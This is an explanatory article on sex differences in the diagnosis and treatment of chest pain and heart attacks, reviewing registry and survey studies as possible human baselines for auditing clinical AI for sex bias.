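# Sex differences in cardiac and chest-pain care as a human baseline for auditing clinical AI

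## Chest pain, heart disease and what a human baseline is

Coronary artery disease is a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart muscle with blood. It causes chest pain on exertion (angina), and it can also cause a heart attack, in which an artery closes suddenly and part of the muscle dies. The disease is the leading cause of death for both sexes in the United States. Since the late 1980s, researchers have reported that doctors investigate and treat women with the disease less intensively than men. Researchers still disagree about how much of this difference is poor care and how much reflects real differences between the patients.

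The dispute now matters for testing clinical AI. Researchers give AI systems, many of them large language models (LLMs, systems trained on text that answer questions in words), descriptions of patients with chest pain and check whether the advice changes with the patient's sex. If they find a difference, they need something to compare it with. One candidate is a human baseline, which is the measured behaviour of clinicians. Here that means clinicians' sex gap, the rate of a test, treatment or diagnosis in men minus the rate in women, in percentage points. Whether the published studies can supply this baseline depends on what they measured and at which point in a patient's care.

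### From the first pain to follow-up

The American *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) reports that chest pain brings American adults to emergency departments more than 6.5 million times a year. Only 5.1% of these patients have an acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and the unstable angina that can precede them. So most of the work is ruling it out, and a clinician can err either by sending home a patient who is having a heart attack or by putting a healthy person through an invasive test.

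Women with chest pain tend to take longer than men to reach hospital. *Sex differences in the management and outcome of acute coronary syndrome* (Mousavi, Lamm and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese study of more than 82,000 patients in which women with the most urgent type of heart attack arrived 1.4 hours later than men. *Changing clinical perspectives on sex and healthcare disparities in ischaemic heart disease* (Maas, Cenko and colleagues, 2025) cites French data in which the patient's own delay explains most of the extra time. That delay is a real difference between women and men, but it occurs before any clinician is involved, so it does not belong in a baseline of clinicians' behaviour.

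The clinician then asks what the pain feels like, how it began, where it spreads and what brings it on. New or changing pain counts as acute. Stable angina is pain that recurs predictably, usually on exertion, because heart arteries are narrowed or work poorly. The sources seem to disagree about whether chest pain is as common in women as in men. Gulati and colleagues hold that it is equally common in women and men with an acute coronary syndrome, and cite a study of heart attack patients aged 55 or younger in which 87% of women and 89.5% of men had it. In that study, 61.9% of women and 54.8% of men also reported at least three other symptoms. A meta-analysis of over a million patients, summarized in *Gender disparities in coronary artery disease*, found an odds ratio of 0.67 for chest pain in women compared with men.

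An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. When the event is common, the ratio makes the difference between the groups look larger than the percentages do. If 90% of men have chest pain, their odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.67 gives women odds of about 6 to 1, or 86%, so the two findings are much closer than they look.

When interpreting a patient's history, doctors have traditionally sorted chest pain into "typical" and "atypical". Gulati and colleagues discourage the word "atypical" because other doctors take it to mean harmless. They also warn that physicians and standard risk scores often underestimate women's risk.

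The patient should have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within ten minutes of arrival. A characteristic rise in the trace, called ST elevation, points to a STEMI, the type of heart attack in which the artery must be reopened immediately. A Swedish study reviewed in *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O’Malley, 2026) found that the interval between first symptoms and a diagnostic ECG was longer in women, though that interval includes the patient's own delay. Women also show less extensive ST elevation (Martínez-Sellés, Martínez-Sellés and Martínez-Sellés, 2021, *Sex, Lies, and Coronary Artery Disease*), so reading everyone's ECG by the same rule may miss a STEMI more often in women.

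The next step is a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A value above the 99th percentile of a reference population indicates injury, and a rise or fall between samples indicates that the injury is recent. Diagnosing a heart attack without ST elevation (an NSTEMI) depends heavily on troponin. The most sensitive versions of the test have different thresholds for women and men. A hospital that uses a single threshold can therefore have a sex gap in diagnoses even if its clinicians treat all patients alike.

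If these tests show no heart attack, or if the pain was stable to begin with, doctors next consider whether the coronary arteries are narrow. Low-risk patients need no urgent test. For patients at intermediate risk of an acute syndrome, *Chest Pain Evaluation* (2023), a summary for family doctors, recommends a CT scan of the coronary arteries over stress testing, in which staff look for signs that the heart muscle lacks blood while the patient exercises or takes a drug. Martínez-Sellés and colleagues report that women with chest pain are less likely to get an exercise ECG and that noninvasive tests are less reliable in women. Some of the gap in testing comes from the guidance itself, under which doctors choose whom to test partly by pretest probability, the chance of disease before the test given age, sex and symptoms.

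High-risk patients go directly to coronary angiography, X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries through a catheter. Older studies call it cardiac catheterization. By convention, a narrowing of at least 50% counts as obstructive. Doctors may then restore blood flow (revascularization) with either a stent placed through the catheter (percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI) or bypass surgery. Care can differ by sex both when doctors decide whom to refer for angiography and when they decide what to do about the result.

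The patient goes home with drugs to prevent another event, such as statins to lower cholesterol, and ideally with a referral to cardiac rehabilitation, a programme of exercise, risk-factor control and psychological support. Maas and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which 41.4% of men and 21.8% of women received optimal drug treatment. *Acute coronary syndromes across the lifespan of women* (Donisan, Hagan and colleagues, 2026) lists too few referrals to rehabilitation among the problems in women's care. But in Canadian registry data that Mousavi and colleagues cite, women left hospital with the recommended drugs more often than men.

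### Older patients, open arteries

Women develop coronary disease seven to ten years later than men on average. Smoking eliminates that delay. Donisan and colleagues put the first heart attack at age 73.4 in women who do not smoke and 60.3 in women who do. Older patients have more other illnesses, which may lead a doctor to avoid an invasive procedure in either sex. Researchers therefore report an adjusted difference, the sex gap that remains after statistically accounting for age, other illnesses and similar factors, but they can adjust only for factors that were recorded.

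Women also have symptoms or a heart attack without a blocked artery more often than men. Maas and colleagues report that among 322,523 heart attack patients in a US registry, 10.5% of women and 3.4% of men had no obstructive narrowing. In ISCHEMIA, a large trial in people with stable disease and objective signs of a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, 34.4% of women and 11.3% of men had no such narrowing.

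A stent cannot help a patient who has a poor blood supply to the heart but no obstructed artery. *Reappraising Ischemic Heart Disease in Women* estimates that about three-quarters of these patients are women, so good medicine alone would produce a lower revascularization rate in women. A clear angiogram should not reassure these patients, because angiography resolves detail only down to about 0.3 mm and cannot exclude disease in the small vessels that regulate blood flow, which are about 0.1 mm wide. Doctors who rely on a CT scan alone could send many of these women home with a treatable condition.

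### Sex, gender and the letter in the file

Heidari, Babor and colleagues (2016), in *Sex and Gender Equity in Research*, define sex as a set of biological attributes, such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, and gender as socially constructed roles, behaviours and identities. Studies of patient care rarely measure gender. Veenhuizen and O’Malley collected 41 papers from 2018 to 2023 on treatment differences across medicine, 15 of them cardiovascular, and found that all used administrative sex, the sex in the patient's record. Of the 38 papers that were purely retrospective case series, 33 showed a significant difference in treatment. That count deserves some caution because nine of the 38 had no multivariate analysis and 13 did not describe the patients' other illnesses.

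"Sex" is thus the accurate word for what these studies compare, but a doctor who reads "woman" in a file may be responding to biology (a lower chance of a blocked artery) or to a social expectation (that she is probably anxious). Nobody can separate the two from hospital records alone, or from an AI test that swaps a single word.

### The 1991 studies and the Yentl syndrome

The July 25, 1991 issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* shaped the lasting concern about unequal cardiac care. One study in it examined 1987 hospital discharges for coronary heart disease, 49,623 in Massachusetts and 33,159 in Maryland. After adjustment for diagnosis, age, heart failure, diabetes, race and insurance, men's odds of angiography were 28% higher than women's in Massachusetts and 15% higher in Maryland, and their odds of revascularization were 45% and 27% higher. To check whether hospitals' different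 admission thresholds for men and women explained the gap, the researchers repeated the analysis on patients with a diagnosed heart attack, whom any hospital would be expected to admit. The ratios stayed about the same. However, the researchers did not adjust for how bad the angina was or how narrow the arteries were.

Steingart, Packer and colleagues (1991), in *Sex differences in the management of coronary artery disease*, had more information about symptoms. They reviewed the earlier care of 1,842 men and 389 women who had joined a drug trial after a heart attack. Similar shares had had angina before the heart attack (26% of men, 24% of women), and the women reported more disability from it. Yet 27.3% of the men and only 15.4% of the women had undergone catheterization, a gap of 11.9 percentage points. The rates for bypass surgery were 12.7% and 5.9%. After adjustment, men were still twice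 as likely as women to have had an invasive procedure.

Among the patients who did have a catheterization, though, Steingart and colleagues found that bypass surgery was equally common in women and men. The gap in surgery seems to have arisen earlier, at the referral for catheterization. A baseline that counts bypass operations per patient with heart disease will therefore show a gap that disappears when they are counted per catheterized patient. The sample is also unusual because everyone in it went on to have a heart attack that weakened the heart, so the study offers little evidence about the many people whose chest pain turned out to be harmless.

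The name comes from *The Yentl syndrome* (Healy, 1991), an editorial in the same issue. Yentl is the film heroine who disguises herself as a man to become a rabbi. Healy argued that a woman had to prove herself "just like a man", by turning out to have severe coronary disease, before doctors treated her as they would treat a man. Many people now use the phrase more broadly. If Healy was right, the gap should mostly disappear among patients with equally severe disease. The bypass figures fit that prediction. *Sex differences in use of interventional cardiology persist after risk adjustment* reports later Italian data that do not fit it, because women remained less likely to undergo revascularization even though accounting for severity narrowed the gap somewhat. *Gender bias revisited* notes that other researchers found no bias at all.

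The Massachusetts and Maryland figures also did not show whether either sex was getting the wrong care. The researchers acknowledged that women might have had too few procedures, men too many, or both the appropriate number.

### Four yardsticks for an AI system

The usual way to look for sex bias in an AI system is a paired test, in which the tester presents the same case twice and changes only the patient's sex. Suppose the advice changes too. The tester can judge the difference by any of four yardsticks:

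1. **Equal treatment:** the system should show no difference between women and men on identical cases.
2. **Clinicians on the same cases:** the system's difference should be no larger than the one clinicians show on those cases.
3. **Medical evidence:** the system's difference should match the one that guidelines and patients' outcomes support.
4. **Hospital records:** the system's difference should match the one in records of actual care.

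Only the second and fourth use a human baseline. An invented example shows how much the verdicts can differ. A system recommends angiography for 50% of the male versions of a set of cases and 44% of the female versions, a sex gap of 6 percentage points.

| Yardstick | Sex gap it calls for (invented) | Verdict on a gap of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 0 | Fails |
| Clinicians on the same cases | At most 10 | Passes |
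| Medical evidence | 3 | Fails: too large |
| Hospital records | 15 | Fails: too small |

The last two rows imply opposite changes to the system. To match the records, a developer would have to widen a gap that is already too wide according to the medical evidence.

Equal treatment conflicts with medical evidence wherever sex is medically relevant. A system that applies one troponin threshold to everybody gives men and women with otherwise identical cases the same advice, which is wrong under any guideline that sets separate thresholds. Comparing the system with clinicians has a different weakness, because if doctors underestimate women's risk, a system that does the same will pass. Hospital records reflect patients' ages, open arteries and late arrival as well as doctors' decisions, and they don't list a woman as a heart attack patient if nobody recognized her heart attack.

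Records can also show a justified gap in treatment between men and women. Women in ISCHEMIA had fewer revascularizations than men because they had less obstructive disease, and Maas and colleagues report no significant difference in the trial's main outcome (hazard ratio 0.93 for women against men, where 1 means equal risk; 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.13). But a system that reproduced that gap in paired cases with the same angiogram would be making a mistake, because the obstruction is identical in both versions. The size of the difference the evidence supports depends on how much information the case description contains. The patient's sex changes the odds of a blocked artery when the description is only "chest pain, aged 55", but changes them very little once the angiogram is included.

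## Heart attack treatment in hospital registries

Most figures on women's cardiac care come from hospital registries. For every patient with a given diagnosis, hospitals record the same items, such as age, other illnesses, procedures and drugs, and researchers later compare the women with the men. STEMI is a good place to start because the recommended treatment, immediately reopening the artery, is the same for both sexes. Doctors have less room for judgement here than with vaguer chest pain, so a sex gap is harder to explain.

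### New York State, 2013 to 2015

Hannan and colleagues (2020), in *Sex differences in the treatment and outcomes of patients hospitalized with ST-elevation*, compared women and men among 23,809 STEMI patients who came to New York's nonfederal hospitals. After adjustment, women's odds of revascularization were 0.64 times men's (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.69) and were lower in every age group. Women's odds of dying in hospital or within 30 days were 1.15 times men's (1.04 to 1.28).

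The percentage-point gap between men and women implied by an odds ratio of 0.64 depends on the men's rate. If 70% of men have revascularization, about 60% of women do, a gap of 10 percentage points. If 90% of men have it, the gap is only about 5 points. Auditing an AI system against this finding therefore requires the men's rate as well as the ratio.

Women had fewer procedures and more deaths than men, but the missed procedures do not seem to fully explain the extra deaths. Hannan and colleagues compared deaths separately among patients who did and did not have revascularization. Among those who did, women's odds of death were 1.30 times men's (1.10 to 1.53), a larger excess than among all patients. If missed procedures were the whole explanation, there should have been no excess in this group. Among patients who did not have revascularization, women had no excess of deaths, and women aged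 45 to 64 died less often than men (odds ratio 0.68, 0.48 to 0.97).

The lower death rate among untreated women than among untreated men is hard to interpret. Doctors may leave men untreated mainly when the men are close to death, but may also leave women untreated when an angiogram shows no blockage or when they underestimate the women's risk. The untreated women would then be healthier than the untreated men to begin with, so their lower death rate would not show that they were better off without the procedure.

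New York also publishes the results of its stent and bypass procedures. *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (2025) notes that invasive treatment is less common in states with such public reporting, though the reasons are speculative. If doctors there avoid the patients most likely to die, this would affect women more, since women with a STEMI are older and sicker on average. That is one reason to be careful about applying New York's figures elsewhere.

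### How the gap has changed

In *Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes*, Schoenenberger‐Berzins, Messerli and colleagues examined whether the Yentl syndrome is vanishing, using AMIS Plus, a Swiss registry in which 84 hospitals enrolled 48,357 heart attack patients from 2007 to 2024. For STEMI, the sex gap in PCI fell from 8.8 percentage points in 2007–2012 to 3.2 in 2013–2018 and 2.7 in 2019–2024. For NSTEMI, the gap was 14.8, 6.3 and 7.4 points in the same periods. Nearly all of the improvement came between the first two periods. The confidence intervals for the last two periods overlap for both types of heart attack, so there is no clear evidence that the gap is still closing.

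The gap in Australia is larger. Kazi, Marschner and colleagues (2025), in *Sex differences in management and outcomes of people with ST‐elevation myocardial infarction*, counted procedures within seven days for all 29,435 first STEMI admissions in New South Wales from 2011 to 2020. Over the decade, 71.9% of women and 85.1% of men had angiography, and 54.4% of women and 70.0% of men had PCI. Rates rose steeply for both sexes, and somewhat faster for women.

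| Registry | Heart attack | Procedure | Sex gap in first period (points) | Sex gap in last period (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (Schoenenberger‐Berzins and colleagues) | STEMI | PCI | 8.8 (2007–2012) | 2.7 (2019–2024) |
| Switzerland | NSTEMI | PCI | 14.8 (2007–2012) | 7.4 (2019–2024) |
| New South Wales (Kazi and colleagues) | STEMI | Angiography | 13.9 (2011–2013) | 11.1 (2019–2020) |
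| New South Wales | STEMI | PCI | 16.5 (2011–2013) | 12.8 (2019–2020) |

Kazi and colleagues also report that, after adjustment for age group, intensive care and other illnesses, the share of patients having angiography rose by 2.7 percentage points a year in women and 1.5 in men. At those rates, the gap would narrow by about 9 points over the seven and a half years between the midpoints of the first and last periods, whereas the raw gap narrowed by less than 3.

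Part of the reason may be that the women's recorded illnesses increased faster than the men's, so the model adjusts the results as if hospitals were treating increasingly sick women. The patients may not really have been sicker. The share with recorded diabetes doubled from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 18.9% in 2014–2016, which is too fast for a change in health and more likely reflects a change in the records.

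In the same study, the share of patients who died within a year fell from 15.8% to 3.5%, but the death records stopped on December 31, 2020, so patients admitted in 2020 were followed for less than a full year.

With NSTEMI, doctors have more discretion about whether and when to do an angiogram. Nadarajah and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific presentation, care, and clinical events in individuals admitted with NSTEMI*, followed 2,947 patients at 287 centres in 59 countries. Doctors performed angiography on 83.0% of women and 89.5% of men. Death rates within 30 days did not differ by sex.

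In England and Wales, *Sex-based analysis of NSTEMI processes of care and outcomes by hospital* (Weight, Moledina and colleagues, 2024) found angiography in 58% of women and 75% of men, a gap of 17 points, across 305,014 admissions from 2010 to 2017. The older dates may account for some of the contrast with the international registry. The choice of hospitals may account for more, because the British figures come from a national audit, while centres that volunteer for an international research registry probably do more angiography on all patients.

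### Adjusting for age

To adjust for age, researchers in effect compare women with men of the same age and then average the results. A regression model does this for many factors at once. Hungarian hospitals must by law report every acute coronary syndrome, and Sári, Heesch and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-related differences in care and prognosis in acute coronary syndrome*, used 76,153 of those reports from 2014 to 2019. Their figures for deaths within 30 days show how much age can matter:

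| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Under 50 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 50 to 80 | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| Over 80 | 28.8% | 27.1% |

Women's death rate was 4.4 percentage points higher than men's overall, but never more than 1.7 points higher within an age group. The overall difference was larger because roughly 27% of the women and 11% of the men were over 80, the age group with the highest death rate for both sexes.

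Sivanesan, Gąsecka and colleagues (2025), in *Sex differences in the presentation and management of acute coronary syndrome patients*, found the same pattern in 5,023 patients at nine Dutch hospitals. Women's odds of dying within three years were 1.28 times men's before adjustment. After adjustment for age alone, they were 0.87 times men's, with a confidence interval that included 1.

Age explains less of the gap in treatment. Hannan's ratio of 0.64 is an adjusted figure, and women had fewer procedures than men at every age.

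Adjusting for age can also hide a problem. Suppose doctors wrongly withhold angiography from patients over 80, at the same rate for women and men. Women would miss angiography more often, because a larger share of women than men with heart attacks are over 80, yet the age-adjusted difference would be zero. A paired test of an AI system changes the patient's sex but not the age, so it also cannot detect a system that disadvantages women by undertreating older patients.

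### Adjusting for late arrival

Sári and colleagues divided the delay in STEMI into two parts. The median time from the start of pain to first medical contact was 130 minutes in women and 110 in men. The median time from that contact to the reopening of the artery was 135 minutes in women and 125 in men. Most, but not all, of the extra delay in women therefore came before any clinician was involved. Among all patients in the register, 73.1% of women and 80.0% of men went directly to a hospital that could do PCI. A researcher who adjusts for total delay removes both the patient's share and the share for which ambulances and hospitals are responsible.

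Some of the delay is associated with age rather than sex. Doolub, Mamas and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the sex gap in time delays and mortality in ST-segment elevation*, studied 123,829 Polish patients who had PCI for a STEMI. The median time from pain to PCI was 240 minutes for women and 214 for men. The researchers then matched 36,821 women with men of similar age, weight and medical history. Their table for the matched pairs gives 225 minutes for women and 240 for men, which would reverse the finding, but the paper still concludes that women wait longer. The columns may be swapped, because about 94% of the women stayed in the matched sample and dropping the other 6% could hardly cut the women's median by 15 minutes. If so, matching reduced the difference from 26 minutes to 15.

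The time to the first ECG is a better measure of what hospitals do, because it is measured from the patient's arrival. *Sex Disparities in Acute Myocardial Infarction Diagnosis and Treatment* (2025) covers 1,098 STEMI and 2,179 NSTEMI patients at two urban US emergency departments from 2022 to 2024. The median time to an ECG was three minutes shorter for men. Men's odds of waiting longer than the recommended ten minutes were 0.64 times women's (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.82), which makes women's odds about 1.6 times men's. Among patients whose main complaint was chest pain, the men-to-women odds ratio was 0.74 (0.56 to 0.97). Differences in what patients report on arrival may therefore explain part of the gap, but women with chest pain still had higher odds of a late ECG than men with chest pain.

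Women with a STEMI who walked in also waited longer for PCI, a median of 101 minutes compared with 86 for men. Once the researchers controlled for the time to the ECG, sex no longer significantly predicted a late PCI. That suggests the delay arises early, at the front desk or in triage. But with only 306 women in the STEMI group, the study could have missed a modest further delay after the ECG.

### Adjusting for unblocked arteries

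In the 59-country cohort, 15.8% of the women and 6.3% of the men who had angiography had no obstructed artery. Stents are not meant for such patients, so a fair comparison of PCI rates excludes these patients.

Among patients with an obstruction, PCI was equally common in both sexes, at 74.3% (941 of 1,266 women and 2,473 of 3,330 men), calculated from the counts in Sivanesan and colleagues. They report that women had less PCI even after patients with no obstruction were excluded, 64.3% against 69.5%, but those percentages still include all patients in the denominator. Bypass surgery rates do differ, at 10.6% of women and 15.0% of men, perhaps because more of the men had disease in several arteries.

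This adjustment works for PCI but not for angiography, because nobody knows whether the arteries are open until the angiogram is done. A doctor may reasonably expect fewer blockages in women, but a woman who never has the test cannot be counted as having either open or blocked arteries.

### Adjusting for treatment

Weight and colleagues compared women's and men's odds of dying in hospital. After they adjusted for age, other illnesses and the severity of the heart attack, women's odds were 1.22 times men's. Also adjusting for drug treatment reduced the ratio to 1.12, and further adjusting for revascularization reduced it to 0.99.

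The last figure compares women and men who received the same treatment, so it does not prove that women fared equally well. Treatment often differed in this registry, where 39% of women and 58% of men had revascularization. Unlike age, revascularization is part of the care a hospital provides, so adjusting for it removes the difference in care that an auditor wants to measure.

The figures are consistent with undertreatment causing deaths among women, but they do not establish it. Patients must survive long enough to receive a stent, and doctors tend not to operate on people who are already dying, so treated patients would survive more often even if the procedure had no effect. Hannan also found that women died more often than men even after revascularization, which suggests other causes, at least in STEMI.

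Many registries don't record frailty, but in the 59-country study doctors gave their reasons for not doing an angiogram. PACE-CME's summary for physicians, *Sex differences in presentation, care quality, and outcomes of NSTEMI* (2023), notes that frailty was the only reason significantly more common in women. Doctors gave it for 16.7% of the women who didn't have the test and 7.8% of the men. That is 2.8% of all women and 0.8% of all men, so frailty as recorded accounts for about 2 points of the 6.5-point gap in angiogram rates. The other 4.5 points need another explanation, and doctors could also judge frailty differently in women and men.

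### Cardiogenic shock and the family's wishes

Up to a tenth of heart attacks lead to cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can no longer pump enough blood to keep the organs working. *Among Women With Heart Attack-Related Cardiogenic Shock* (Society for Cardiovascular Angiography & Interventions, 2026) describes a study of such patients at 13 New York hospitals, presented in April 2026. In the study, 78% of women and 86% of men had an angiogram. Among those who had one, PCI was about equally common (57% and 58%), so the gap arose at the decision to do the angiogram, much as it did in Steingart's patients 35 years earlier.

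The researchers read the charts to find out why some patients had not had angiography. Among these patients, the leading reason in women was patient or family preference, at 47%, compared with 24% in men. These percentages imply that about 10% of all women and 3% of all men went without angiography for this reason, a difference of 7 points that makes up nearly all of the 8-point gap in angiography between women and men.

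In its release, SCAI attributes the decisions to the severity of the illness rather than to sex. After adjustment for age, kidney function, type of heart attack and cardiac arrest, women's odds of conservative treatment were 1.18 times men's, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.78. The ratio from the raw rates is about 1.7. The interval includes both no difference and a difference as large as the unadjusted one, so it cannot rule out an effect of sex.

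The evidence on communication is weaker still, because the researchers reviewed charts and did not observe any conversations. One of them, the cardiologist Miguel Alvarez Villela, said the study shows that how doctors inform patients and families can influence the decision. But "family preference" could mean that a woman had firm wishes of her own, that her children decided for her, or that a doctor presented the procedure as hopeless and then recorded that the family had declined.

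The numbers are also small. According to the release, none of the 1,374 patients had an angiogram, which cannot be right given the rates it reports. If 1,374 is the whole group, the reasons for not doing an angiogram come from roughly 230 charts. A larger US registry suggests the opposite about drug treatment. In an analysis of 17,195 shock patients from 2008 to 2017, summarized in NEJM Clinician, women remained less likely to receive the recommended drugs after adjustment for patient and hospital factors.

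### After discharge

Sári and colleagues report that 80.8% of women and 86.0% of men received statins at discharge. These are percentages of everyone admitted, including patients who died in hospital and so never received a discharge prescription. A larger share of the women had died. A rough calculation that excludes everyone who died within 30 days puts the rates at about 95% for women and 96% for men, which reduces the gap from 5 percentage points to about 1.

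Early deaths cannot explain the prescription gaps in *Sex-Related Differences in Outpatient Healthcare of Acute Coronary Syndrome*, which covers 63,442 Italian patients who got through the first year without a further clinical event. Among these patients, 78% of women and 90% of men had a statin prescription, and women who had one took it less consistently. The differences persisted when the researchers matched women with similar men, though some became smaller.

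Women receive some treatments less often than men, but not all. In the Dutch registry, 44.6% of women and 48.3% of men left hospital with all five recommended types of drug, but women received beta-blockers more often (72.1% against 68.8%). In the 59-country cohort, 81.9% of women and 90.0% of men received a P2Y12 inhibitor, a drug that keeps platelets from clumping. Some of that gap may be sensible prescribing, because these drugs can cause bleeding and 51.7% of the women had a high bleeding risk score, compared with 17.6% of the men.

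The systematic review *Gender Differences in Clinical Practice Regarding Coronary Heart Disease* found ten studies of cardiac rehabilitation. Seven reported worse referral, attendance or completion in women, two reported better results in women, and one found no difference. McFeely and Bittner (2025) add in *Sex and Gender-Based Differences in Outcomes of Cardiac Rehabilitation Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* that the obstacles women describe have not changed much over time.

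In *Cardiac rehabilitation after myocardial infarction*, de Fouw, Hersbach and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch hospital that referred all its patients to rehabilitation. Of the 74 women, 39 took part (53%), compared with 133 of 197 men (68%). Because the hospital referred everyone, differences in doctors' referrals can't explain this gap, and sex no longer predicted participation once the model included age. In Hungary, 20.9% of women and 21.4% of men who survived 30 days had rehabilitation, a difference well within chance.

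The one cohort that measured specialist review directly found only a slight difference between women and men. *When gender matters* reports that 93.0% of women and 96.1% of men in this Spanish cohort saw a cardiologist within a year of their heart attack. The difference may be larger during the hospital admission. In England and Wales, 44% of women and 52% of men with an NSTEMI were under a cardiologist's care in hospital, and patients treated by other doctors may be less likely to have an angiogram.

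### Using a registry gap in an audit

An auditor can use a registry to find the steps at which women's and men's care diverges. In both the Dutch and New York shock data, it seems to diverge more at the decision to do an angiogram than at the choice of a stent afterwards. Test cases that stop just before the angiogram are therefore more likely to expose a problem than cases that include its result.

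The size of the sex gap in a registry is a poor standard for testing an AI on pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex, because the women and men in a registry also differ in age, delay in reaching care, frailty and coronary disease. Even a well-adjusted gap only approximates the effect of changing the same patient's sex. Experiments in which doctors judge otherwise identical patients come closer to measuring that effect. Registries also miss women whose heart attacks went undiagnosed because the troponin threshold was too high for women.

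A registry gap is more useful for checking a system in actual use. A hospital can measure its own sex gap in angiography before and after it introduces the system, using the same definitions and the same kinds of patients. If the gap widens, the hospital has reason to investigate, even though it cannot tell from the figures alone which rate was right.

The human baseline depends heavily on the period, and at least as much on the place. In Switzerland, the sex gap in PCI for NSTEMI was 14.8 points in 2007–2012 and 7.4 in 2019–2024. A system that recommended PCI for NSTEMI with a 10-point gap across a hospital's patients would therefore look better than Swiss practice in the earlier period but worse than in the later one. Around 2019 and 2020, the gap in PCI for STEMI was about 3 points in Switzerland and 13 in New South Wales.

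## Stable angina in Europe: undertreatment or sound judgement

Patients in a hospital heart attack registry have already been diagnosed. With stable angina, a doctor must often decide whether to test for a narrowed artery from only the patient's account of pain on exertion. If women have fewer tests than men, doctors may be neglecting them, or may be right to expect fewer narrowed arteries in women.

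A 2008 meta-analysis of 74 reports from 31 countries, summarized by HealthDay, found angina slightly more common in women than in men, with a female-to-male ratio of 1.20. Angina was also more often the first sign of coronary disease in women (47%) than in men (26%) in 26 years of data from the American Framingham study, cited by Daly (2023) in *Gender related differences in patient presentation, management and outcome across different manifestations*.

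### The Euro Heart Survey

In 2002, cardiologists across Europe enrolled outpatients they had just diagnosed with stable angina. Daly, Clemens and colleagues (2006), in *Gender differences in the management and clinical outcome of stable angina*, analysed 3,779 of these patients, 42% women. Cardiologists made the diagnosis by clinical assessment, so a patient could enter the survey before any test had shown a narrowed artery. The survey excluded people with the most severe class of symptoms, a previous revascularization or a heart attack in the past year, so for most of the patients the cardiologist still had the main decisions to make.

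The women and men were more alike than those in the heart attack registries. The women's mean age was 62 and the men's was 60, and the women had slightly worse symptoms, with 32% in the mildest class compared with 39% of the men. Yet Daly reports that cardiologists carried out or planned angiography within four weeks for 47% of the men and 34% of the women. The gap was smaller for exercise ECGs (78% of men and 73% of women), and nuclear scans of the heart's blood supply were about equally common (13% and 15%).

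After adjustment for age, other illnesses and symptoms, women's odds of an exercise ECG were 0.81 times men's (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.95), and their odds of angiography were 0.59 times men's (0.48 to 0.72). The raw percentages for angiography give an odds ratio of 0.58, so these factors explain almost none of that gap.

Daly and colleagues also found that women received statins and antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin less often than men, even after tests had confirmed coronary disease. The difference was modest. In a table that appears to cover these patients, 78% of men and 71% of women took both kinds of drug, while beta-blockers were, if anything, more common in women. Women with confirmed disease also had 0.68 times men's odds of revascularization within a year.

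The most worrying result is that, among patients with confirmed disease, women were about twice as likely as men to die or have a heart attack within a year (hazard ratio 2.09, 1.13 to 3.85), after adjustment for age, diabetes, heart function and the severity of the coronary disease. Either undertreatment or selection could explain this. If cardiologists sent mainly the sickest-looking women for angiography, and the adjustment did not fully account for this, the women with confirmed disease would do worse than the men even with identical treatment. The interval is also wide, and only 80% of the original patients had follow-up data suitable for analysis.

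### General practice in Liverpool

Crilly, Bundred and colleagues (2007), in *Gender differences in the clinical management of patients with angina pectoris*, studied patients treated by family doctors. In late 2001, trained data managers read the records of eight Liverpool practices that served 15% of the city's population. They found 1,162 patients who had received nitrates, which treat angina, in the previous three years and whose doctors had recorded an unequivocal diagnosis. The women were older than the men (70.5 versus 66.9 years on average), and a smaller share of them had had a heart attack (25% versus 43%).

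| Survey | Test or treatment | Men | Women | Sex gap (points) | Women's adjusted odds relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (Daly and colleagues) | Exercise ECG | 78% | 73% | 5 | 0.81 |
| Europe | Angiography | 47% | 34% | 13 | 0.59 |
| Liverpool (Crilly and colleagues) | Exercise ECG | 54% | 42% | 13 | 0.76 |
| Liverpool | Angiography | 37% | 22% | 15 | 0.62 |
| Liverpool | Revascularization | 25% | 12% | 13 | 0.52 |

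The women-to-men odds ratios for Liverpool are the inverse of the published men-to-women ratios. The article reports an angiography gap of 9.5 percentage points, but its counts (228 of 610 men and 123 of 552 women) give a gap of 15.

The two surveys produced very similar results for angiography, although one covers a few weeks after a cardiologist's assessment and the other covers a patient's whole record. A lack of appointments cannot explain the Liverpool gap, because the women saw their doctors slightly more often than the men did. When Crilly and colleagues adjusted for the number of visits, the ratio for revascularization hardly changed.

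Liverpool also had a gap after the angiogram. Dividing revascularizations by angiograms gives 67% for men and 54% for women. In Steingart's 1991 study, by contrast, the gap in bypass surgery disappeared among catheterized patients. The Liverpool gap could exist because more of the women than the men had open arteries, but the researchers had no measure of the severity of coronary disease.

That excuse does not apply to beta-blockers after a heart attack. Among these patients, 40% of men and 25% of women were taking the drug, and men's adjusted odds of taking it were 1.83 times women's (1.12 to 3.00). Statin use did not differ significantly between the sexes after adjustment.

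### The case for sound judgement

Bickell, Pieper and colleagues (1992), in *Referral patterns for coronary artery disease treatment*, asked whether the patients who did not get surgery would have benefited from it. They studied 5,795 people with coronary disease documented by catheterization at one referral centre between 1969 and 1984. Doctors referred 46% of the men and 44% of the women for bypass surgery, but the difference between the sexes varied with risk. Among patients at low risk of cardiac death, men's odds of referral were 1.28 times women's (1.05 to 1.58), rising to 1.73 times in 1980 to 1984. Among high-risk patients, the same ratio was 0.84 (0.68 to 1.04).

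The extra operations in men were therefore concentrated among those whose survival surgery improved little or not at all. Bickell and colleagues suggest that women's referral pattern may have been more appropriate, in which case closing the gap would mean operating on fewer men. But bypass surgery also relieves angina, and a patient may reasonably want it for that reason.

 Everyone in the study had also already had a catheterization, so it cannot show whether enough women reached that stage.

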